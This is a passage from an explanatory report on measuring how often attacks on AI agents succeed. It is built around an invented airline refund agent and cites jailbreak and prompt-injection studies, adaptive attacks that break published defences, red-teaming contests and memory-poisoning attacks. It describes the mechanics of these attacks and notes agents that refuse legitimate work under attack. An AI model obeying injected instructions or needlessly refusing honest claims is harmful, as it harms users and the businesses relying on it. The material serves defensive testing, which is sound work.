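The choice of test goals can also make a rate meaningless. A large study by Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in the category of political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, so a model could be counted as failing for answering yes. The airline would make the same error if it counted an attack as successful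 when the agent says that it can change a refund card, so its test should count only payments.

Success rates are also hard to compare across categories. If an agent leaks addresses in 30 per cent of privacy tests and diverts money in 10 per cent of payment tests, it may be more vulnerable to leaks, or the testers may have written easier goals for the privacy tests. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable when the goals reflect what users ask a deployed system to do. The airline could draw goals from its records of past fraud, although these include only the fraud that somebody noticed.

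### One attempt or 392

The clearest example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a study by Huang and colleagues. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model. They concluded that their method was more effective.

Their method obtained 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings that control how the model chooses words. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. The established method obtained only one answer to each request. In effect, 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single attempt does.

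This difference matters a great deal even when individual attempts rarely work. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98.

The calculation is the same as for pass@k, with the attacker's success in place of the agent's. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better, and testing more requests would not have helped. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the established method also gets 392 attempts. The researchers could have done this because that method had gone through 500 versions of its attack on each request before the final one.

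Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, collecting 49 answers per request under each setting. When they counted single answers, the success rate for the 13B model stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings. When they counted a request as successful if at least one of its 49 answers was successful, the rate rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. Most of the increase came from combining random settings with many attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues had argued that certain settings make a model more vulnerable.

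Repeating a request helps an attacker only if the result varies between attempts, as it does with the refund agent that fails at random. More random settings made the model behave more like that agent. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. They sent each of the 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a highly random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88 per cent, give or take 4 points, and most of the others stayed below 60 per cent.

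The two studies used different judges, so 83 and 88 per cent are not strictly comparable. The 160 requests also include the doubtful ones from the political category, and Llama 2 is too old for the success rates of attacks on it to indicate how today's models would do. But the result shows that a sophisticated method with 50 attempts may succeed mostly because it gets 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many attempts first show that it beats plain repetition.

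Testers can also combine results from several attacks in different ways. In a hypothetical test, three attacks each make one attempt at the same ten goals. The first reaches goals 1 to 4, the second reaches 4 to 6, and the third reaches 7 and 8.

| What testers report | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Best single attack | 4 of 10 | 40% |
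| Goals that at least one attack reached | 8 of 10 | 80% |

Researchers have published all three figures as attack success rates. They have also used the label "Top-1" both for the best single attack and for success with any of several attacks. If testers choose the best single attack and report its success rate using the same goals, that rate may be too high, because an attack that did best partly by luck will probably do worse on new goals.

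Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often describe their calculation of the success rate ambiguously and leave it out of the published code. Correcting the rate afterwards is usually impossible unless the researchers kept detailed records. The airline should therefore record the goal, order and result of every attempt, so that it can later calculate the success rate for one attempt, ten or a hundred.

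### When judge errors make one system look safer

A judge model makes mistakes about attacks as it does about refunds, and the same formula describes their effect, with successful attacks in place of valid outputs. For a single attempt at each goal,

expected attack success rate = true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α),

where α is the attack success probability.

If these error rates differ between two equally vulnerable systems, one will appear more vulnerable than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases for each, but the expected measured success rate is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. Those figures imply the following error rates.

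| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge recognises more of the real successes against B than against A, but it also wrongly counts more failed attacks on B as successes. Its overall accuracy does not show either difference. A buyer would choose system A because of a 14-point lead that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

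Published results suggest that the choice of judge can change which model appears safer. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent. The same researchers noticed that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

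A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense that confuse the model, and a judge may count the confused answer as a success even though it would not help anyone do harm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method, and correcting the results where the differences are large.

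Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless answers as successes and its errors are independent, a system that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 98 per cent of goals after 392 attempts. A judge that works well for single attempts may therefore be useless for a long series of attempts. People can remove the false positives by checking the answers that the judge counts as successes, but this does not find the successes it missed.

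For diverted refunds, the airline can avoid most of this trouble by having a program check the payment record, as in its other refund tests. It would still need people or a judge model to assess attacks that aim to extract private information, since a leaked address may appear only in a message.

### How attempts add up for the refund agent

In this invented example, each attempt to divert a refund has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.995ᴷ.

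| Attempts | Chance of at least one diverted refund |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 500 | 91.8% |

Even if a vendor truthfully reports that the agent resists 99.5 per cent of attacks, a fraudster who sends 100 messages in an evening has about a two in five chance of being paid. After 139 messages, his chance is slightly better than even.

The table also shows that the airline can reduce the risk without changing the agent. If it locks a booking after ten suspicious claims, it cuts the fraudster's chance on that booking from 39.4 to 4.9 per cent. The lock is less effective against a fraudster with ten booking references, because he still has 100 attempts. To estimate its total losses, the airline needs the number of attempts by all fraudsters together. At 0.5 per cent each, 1,000 attempts a month would produce an average of five diverted refunds, whether they came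 from one person or hundreds.

The figure of 39.4 per cent assumes that every booking is equally vulnerable. If vulnerability varies and 0.5 per cent is only the average, the chance of succeeding within 100 attempts on a random booking will be lower. In the extreme case, attacks always work on one booking in 200, perhaps because of a rare type of ticket, and never on the others. A fraudster with a random booking would then have a 0.5 per cent chance however often he tried. As long as his attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on a given booking, 39.4 per cent is the highest chance possible with an average of 0.5 per cent.

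Real attempts are rarely independent. A fraudster who reads each refusal and adjusts his next message may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Repeating the same message gains nothing if the agent always answers it the same way. To learn the success rate for 100 attempts, testers should ideally make 100 attempts at each of many goals and count the goals reached. Extrapolating from single attempts takes less work but relies on untested assumptions.

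### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose testers make one attempt on each of 300 different bookings and none succeeds. By the rule of three, they can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1 per cent, provided the attempts are independent and resemble those the airline will face.

A bound of 1 per cent still allows a serious problem. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, a fraudster would have a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 100. An agent with the 0.5 per cent weakness above would have about a 22 per cent chance of passing the whole test without a failure. To show with the same confidence that a fraudster has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, the testers would need about 5,800 attempts, all unsuccessful.

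If the testers send the same forged notice to all 300 bookings, they learn little about whether a differently worded one would succeed. A grader that misses successful attacks also weakens the result. If it recognised only four in five diverted refunds, the upper bound would rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

According to FedScoop, CAISI concluded from its own hijacking experiments that evaluations need to anticipate weaknesses that may not yet be known. The 300 failed attacks are good evidence that the agent can resist attackers who behave like the testers, but much weaker evidence that it can resist an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the agent's defences.

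### Finding a weakness and estimating a rate

Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, can serve two purposes that call for different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of it as a kind of "existence proof", in which testers look for any attack that works, and one success proves that the weakness exists. Testers don't need a goal distribution for this and can follow whatever looks promising.

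This is enough when a single success would settle the decision. The airline has already decided that the agent fails if it sends even one payment to a stranger's card, so it doesn't need to know whether such attacks work once in 50 attempts or once in 500. It is also enough when the airline intends to repair whatever the testers find. A complete record of one successful attack will help its engineers more than a percentage would, because they can use it to reproduce the fault and see which step went wrong.

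The results of such a search do not give a meaningful rate. If testers divert ten refunds in 200 attempts after spending most of the day on one promising idea, the 5 per cent success rate depends at least as much on how they spent their time as on how vulnerable the agent is. A different team might have found the idea sooner, or missed it. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people searched, for how long and with what skills.

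The airline needs an estimated rate when it compares two agents, checks whether a new filter has reduced the risk, or predicts how much it will lose to fraud. In each case, it has to set the goals, the number of attempts, the attacker's conditions and the grader before the test begins, and keep them the same for every system it compares. To predict losses, it also needs goals and attempts that resemble real fraud, because otherwise even a precise rate will be irrelevant.

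Estimating low rates takes a lot of testing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new filter has halved the success rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, the airline would need about 9,400 independent attempts with the filter and another 9,400 without it. An automated attacker can make that many, but a team of people probably can't. A rule in the payment software that blocks refunds to other cards may again be the better safeguard, and the airline can test it as ordinary software. Such a rule fits NIST's principles for agent identity, which, according to Biometric Update, separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. The airline still has to measure attacks that the rule does not block, such as a false claim for a refund to the fraudster's own card.

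When an organisation needs both kinds of test, it makes sense to search for weaknesses first. After engineers repair the weaknesses that testers find, a separate test estimates how often attacks still succeed. That test needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because an agent that now recognises last month's forged notices may still obey a new one.

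## How strong the attacker in a test must be

Suppose the airline's engineers collect 200 forged notices from past fraud attempts and build a filter that blocks all of them. (The airline's figures in this section are again invented.) The filter may recognise attempts to redirect a refund, or only the layout and phrases that those 200 notices share. The airline can't determine which by testing the filter on the same notices. A fraudster who changes his notice after every rejection will find out, and after a few rounds his notices will no longer resemble the original 200.

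A low attack success rate on a fixed list is therefore evidence only that the agent resists old attacks. To learn how the agent would hold up against someone who studies it, the airline needs testers who make adaptive attacks. Security engineers have worked this way since the nineteenth century, when they began to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works.

### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

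Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Many teams published defences against such changes, but a series of these defences failed against attacks designed to get around them. Automated attacks usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error the most. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to standard attacks but left the classifier's errors in place. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly by estimating the gradient in other ways.

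In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 newer defences. The developers had generally tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. A developer who wants a defence to work may stop attacking it too soon.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of defences for language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Developers often reuse a fixed set of old attacks, or run a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

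### Twelve defences for language models

To show how much the attacker's strength matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The team included Tramèr and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of the defences, Model Armor, is a Google product.

| Approach | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
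|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Added text marks or repeats the trusted request, or steers the model away from harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filters | A separate model checks the input or output | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
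| Hidden checks | The system runs a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design; Data Sentinel: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign, for example, was 2 per cent on the fixed attacks of a benchmark called AgentDojo. When the team tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, as few as 1 per cent succeeded.

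The automated attacks all repeat the same cycle. A program proposes some messages, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best messages. In the reinforcement-learning version, the scores also change the attacking model's parameters, so it gets better at writing attacks. A third version uses the target's gradients, but the researchers found this unreliable for text. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand in case the grader had counted a failed attack as a success.

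They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69 per cent and the participants together succeeded in all. This shows that passing an automated test is not enough. It doesn't show that a single expert would beat the program, because hundreds of people probably made more varied attempts than one program did.

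Readers can't use the rates in the table to rank the defences, because the team followed each developer's own test procedure and these differed. The rates also don't show how much harder a defence makes an attack, because the team gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defender could fairly argue that a filter is worth having if it turns a five-minute fraud into a week's work. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but say that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware.

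In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic cites the study and agrees that fixed lists of attacks give false reassurance. It adds that its own adaptive tests favour the attacker, who practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. For the refund agent, this argument depends on whether anyone at the airline is watching for repeated attempts.

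### What public contests have found

Contests bring in more attackers than most organisations could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers as sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents used 22 models, all of which failed repeatedly. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, succeeded.

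Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The two kinds of attack had different mixes of goals, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the airline has good reason to test hostile attachments at least as hard as hostile messages.

A later contest focused on such hidden attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale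 Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises that attackers hijacked every model at least once and that models differed sharply. In separate tests, CAISI had found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading US ones.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The airline loses the money whether or not the agent's reply reveals the fraud, so it would want the higher figure.

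The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted, because participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions.

A model's general ability predicted its resistance to attack poorly. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a science benchmark and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar benchmark scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think that the developer's training methods matter more. The airline can't assume that the agent that makes the fewest mistakes with refunds is also the hardest to cheat.

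After the contest, the organisers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the others, while none of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a strong model are therefore a better test of a new agent than attacks that beat a weak one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's models did worse on the selected attacks.

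A large number of successes can also exaggerate how much testers have learned. One participant wrote 63 successful submissions that used nearly the same text and together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but reworded copies remained. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns of this problem and reports that training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. The airline should ask how many different methods its testers found as well as how many attempts succeeded.

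### One model, six success rates

Published tests of Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate how much the results depend on the attacker's effort. The model is no longer current, but testers have measured it in more ways than they have most models.

| What testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 contest | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
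| Ten such attempts | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one attack worked | 35.1% |
| 100 such attempts | 63% |

A vendor could quote the first of these figures and a competitor the last, and both would be truthful. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for one, ten and 100 strong attempts, which come from a Gray Swan benchmark. The other figures come from Dziemian and colleagues.

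The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. If every strong attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99 per cent of the time, but the rate measured in the benchmark was 63 per cent. Some scenarios evidently withstand far more attempts than others.

Newer models resist attacks much better. Anthropic tested several with 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest and reported an attacker's chance of succeeding within a given number of attempts.

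| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

These figures come from Anthropic, which tested its own models and a rival's. It ran its own without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so that difference would not have favoured Claude. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because contestants had developed attacks against that model, which makes it look worse.

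The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's own tracker of AI risks, which also allows 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. An airline could reasonably reject a model with a rate like Nvidia's, but should not use these rates to choose between two models that differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

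Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier models. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With an added safeguard that inspects what the agent reads, the success rate fell to 0.18 per cent and the number of scenarios broken fell to four. For an organisation whose attackers can make 200 attempts, the number of scenarios broken is a better measure of risk than the rate per attempt, which understates the danger.

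In a test of browser agents, two safeguards together stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues found that combining filters doesn't solve the problem, but their attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and had a much larger budget. By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios broken within ten attempts of this kind. The rate could be higher for an attacker who tailors attacks to both safeguards.

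Few developers have reported results by number of attack attempts. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had done so for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks. Google and Meta gave no figures for repeated attempts.

### Attempts, hours and cost

Attempts are easy to count, but a message generated in a second counts the same as one that took an expert an afternoon to write. An attempt can also be one message or a long conversation. VentureBeat cites an independent evaluation by Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent in multi-turn conversations. Testers can report expert hours instead, but these are informative only alongside what the testers found, what they knew about the system and how skilled they were.

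The cost to first success is the time or money an attacker spends before an attack works. For scenarios that nobody breaks, testers should record that the cost exceeds the budget, because leaving these scenarios out would make the system look weaker than it is. In Anthropic's coding test, 27 of 40 scenarios remained unbroken after 200 attempts, so the median number of attempts to first success was above 200. An average over only the 13 broken scenarios would have been lower.

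In the refund example, each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, so a fraudster needs 200 attempts on average. If each takes two minutes, he works for 6 hours 40 minutes to steal a $300 refund, or about $45 an hour. A filter that halves the success rate to 0.25 per cent doubles his working time and cuts his earnings to $22.50 an hour, so he might look for an easier target. The airline could not have worked out his hourly earnings from the success rate alone.

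However, the second theft may be much cheaper than the first. If the message that finally worked also works on other bookings, the fraudster can earn $300 every two minutes until somebody notices, and he can sell the message to others. The airline should have testers reuse each successful attack on new bookings and report the cost of both the first attack and the repeat. It should also measure how quickly staff notice and block a repeated attack.

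Effort figures help because the airline partly controls how much effort an attack takes. If it locks a booking after ten suspicious claims, the relevant figure for a fraudster with one booking is the success rate within ten attempts. If anyone can open new claims without limit, the airline needs results for hundreds of attempts. Automated attacks can need far more. One well-known method makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 queries, to write a single short string. A query limit would stop a fraudster from running this method against the airline's system, but the fraudster could still run it on a similar model at home and then try the resulting string on the airline.

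### Attacks through memory

If an agent keeps notes between claims, a fraudster can also attack it through those notes. He might send a harmless-looking message that leads the agent to record a false rule, such as a new list of flights that qualify for refunds. A grader that checks only that conversation will find no successful attack, because the harm occurs later, when the agent applies the rule to other people's claims.

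Suppose the false rule affects 2 per cent of cases and staff find it after a week. At 10,000 cases a month, the agent would mishandle about 47 cases because of one message. In an attack success rate, this would count as one success at most, so the airline also needs to count the later errors.

A test for this needs two stages. Testers first let the attacker write to the agent, then end the conversation and give the agent ordinary claims from other passengers. A copy of the agent that never saw the attack handles the same claims, and the difference in errors is the effect of the planted note. Testers should keep giving both copies claims until the effect disappears or staff remove the note, then restore the original memory before the next attempt. The 2026 contest could not have revealed such attacks, because each attack in it had to work within a single turn of the conversation.

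Tests of capable agents, with or without memory, need isolation from live services and real data.

### A guarantee for small changes

Testing can't cover every attacker, so some researchers instead prove that no attack within certain limits can succeed. This is called certified robustness. The best-known method for image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019.

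The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the chance that it gets the runner-up. The answer then can't change as long as the attacker alters the image by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

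Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of the alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The formula for R comes from the worst case, in which an alteration of size d lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The answer stays the same as long as the top label's probability is higher, so setting the two expressions equal and solving for d gives R.

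For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so

R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by just under 0.64, or 10,000 pixels by just under 0.0064 each, without changing the answer. This guarantee holds against any attacker, however skilled or well funded, which no number of failed attacks could prove. In practice, testers estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

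The guarantee has other drawbacks. It ensures that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. The classifier has to run many times on each image, and the noise makes the images harder to classify. Doubling σ to 1 would double R if the probabilities stayed the same, but if the extra noise lowered pA to 0.7 and raised pB to 0.3, R would fall to about 0.52.

This doesn't apply to the refund agent, because open-ended text has no suitable measure of a small change. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Researchers can certify some text classifiers against a limited number of changed words, but the fraudster can write whatever he likes instead of slightly altering an honest notice. The agent also produces messages and actions instead of choosing one label from a short list, so there is no runner-up label to compare.

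The airline can still get firm guarantees about what the agent can do. For example, the payment rule guarantees that refunds go only to the original card, as long as the software is sound and the agent can't alter the record of that card. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend designs that restrict an agent's powers and stop untrusted text from controlling its actions.

### Resisting attacks and still doing the work

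An agent that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and testers who measure only resistance can easily miss milder versions of this fault. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks in which agents meet hostile instructions, therefore measures useful work with and without an attack. Attacks succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9 per cent against a small Gemini model. But Haiku's score for useful work fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. Successful attacks can explain at most 8.4 of the 22.4 points lost, even if each one ruined a task that would otherwise have gone well. The rest must come from runs in which the attack failed but the agent still didn't do its job properly.

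For the refund agent, such a case might be an honest passenger who forwards a chain of emails in which someone has hidden a hostile instruction. The agent should ignore the instruction and pay the claim. A grader that checks only whether money went to the wrong card would count refusing the claim as a success. A better grader would check that the attacker gained nothing and that the passenger received her refund.

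The same applies to filters. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 10,000 cases are attempts at fraud, and five of them would succeed without a filter. A filter stops 90 per cent of the attempts and sends them to staff, but it also stops 3 per cent of the 9,000 honest claims, which delays 270 passengers. If the attempts that would have succeeded are no harder to spot than the others, the filter prevents 4.5 diverted refunds a month and delays 60 honest passengers for each one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the refunds and the length of the delay.

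The balance gets worse as attackers adapt. If fraudsters learn to get half of their attempts past the filter, it prevents only 2.5 thefts but still delays as many passengers as before. A stricter filter would catch more fraud but delay more people. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the messages that got past filters looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a filter could not block them without also blocking many honest messages. The airline should therefore set the filter using tests in which adaptive attackers and honest passengers use the same version of the agent.

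## From test results to a decision

Test results alone don't tell the airline whether to let its refund agent act alone. It also needs to know what a mistake costs, what reviewers cost and how many mistakes they catch. (The airline's figures in this section are again invented.)

### What each choice costs

Suppose an invalid outcome costs the airline $20 on average, mostly in staff time and lost custom. Reviewing a case costs $3, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the agent's errors. With 10,000 cases a month and an error rate of e,

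cost of acting alone = 10,000 × $20 × e

cost with review = 10,000 × ($3 + 0.1 × $20 × e).

After correction for the judge model's mistakes, the agent's output was valid in 86.2 per cent of cases, so e is 13.8 per cent. If the agent acted alone, its errors would cost 1,380 × $20 = $27,600 a month. Review would cost $30,000 for the reviewers' work and $2,760 for the 138 errors they miss, or $32,760 in total. On these figures, the airline would save $5,160 a month by letting the agent act alone.

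Acting alone and review cost the same when 20e = 3 + 2e, which gives an error rate e of 3/18, or 16.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the agent's error rate runs from 8.7 to 18.9 per cent, so it includes the break-even point. At the lower end, acting alone would save $14,340 a month, and at the upper end it would cost $4,020 a month more than review. The test results therefore support acting alone, but not conclusively.

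The other inputs matter as much as the error rate. If an invalid outcome cost $25 instead of $20, the break-even point would fall to 13.3 per cent and review would be slightly cheaper. If tired reviewers caught only 70 per cent of errors, the break-even point would rise to 21.4 per cent, above the whole interval, and the same test would show that acting alone was cheaper. The airline can measure the reviewers' catch rate by slipping cases with known errors into their queue.

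### What more testing is worth

To exclude the break-even point, the airline needs to cut the margin of error from 5.1 percentage points to 2.9. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this takes 400 × (5.07/2.87)² ≈ 1,250 cases, assuming the estimate stays at 13.8 per cent and the judge's error rates are known exactly.

Even with 1,250 cases, the airline might not get a clear answer. If the true error rate is 13.8 per cent, a new estimate is about as likely to fall above that rate as below it, so the airline would have only about a 50 per cent chance of excluding the break-even point. It would need about 2,500 cases for an 80 per cent chance. If staff graded the cases, about 550 would give the same margin of error as 1,250 graded by the judge.

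More precision is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the airline treats the possible error rates as a bell curve centred on 13.8 per cent, with the test's standard error of 2.6 points, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true rate is above break-even and that acting alone is the wrong choice. Weighting the extra cost at each error rate above break-even by its probability gives an average loss of about $310 a month. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, because a test that revealed the exact error rate would save the airline that much on average.

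If the airline expects its decision to stand for a year, it should pay at most about $3,700 for further tests of the error rate. Having staff grade 550 cases at $3 each would cost $1,650. That may be worthwhile, but careful grading probably takes longer than ordinary review, and even 550 cases would leave some uncertainty. If new refund rules will make the result obsolete next month, the airline should skip further tests and act on the estimate it has.

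### A different mix of cases, and five attackers

In the changed mix, where 40 per cent of cases are complex, the agent's error rate is 25.2 per cent. Letting the agent act alone would cost 2,520 × $20 = $50,400 a month, and review would cost $30,000 + $5,040 = $35,040. The estimate of the error rate is less precise than the one for the ordinary mix. With staff grading the original 400 cases, the margin was 6.5 points, so the interval runs from 18.7 to 31.7 per cent. All of it is above the break-even rate, so review costs less even at the low end.

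The original mix could also include five attackers a month, who each make 100 attempts to divert a refund. Each attacker would have a 39.4 per cent chance of success and would take $5,000 if he succeeded, perhaps by reusing the winning message on other bookings. If the agent acts alone, the expected monthly loss to fraud is 5 × 0.394 × $5,000 = $9,850. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the successful attackers and lock them out, the loss falls to $985. The attackers' 500 attempts are among the 10,000 cases, so they don't add to the cost of reviewing.

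| Situation | Agent alone | With review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | $27,600 | $32,760 | Agent alone |
| Changed mix | $50,400 | $35,040 | Review |
| Original mix and five attackers | $37,450 | $33,745 | Review |

The totals in the last row apply the ordinary error rate to the attackers' claims as well. Leaving those claims out would lower the totals to $36,070 and $33,607, and review would still be cheaper.

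Either the change in the mix or the attacks alone would reverse the decision. Review becomes cheaper once complex cases exceed about 17.5 per cent of the total, a share the airline's staff can work out without grading any outputs. With the original mix, review becomes cheaper with three or more such attackers a month.

The airline could also change the system to lock a booking after ten suspicious claims. If each attacker has only one booking, an attacker's chance of success then falls to 4.9 per cent. Letting the system act alone becomes the cheaper choice again, at about $28,800 compared with $32,900 for review.

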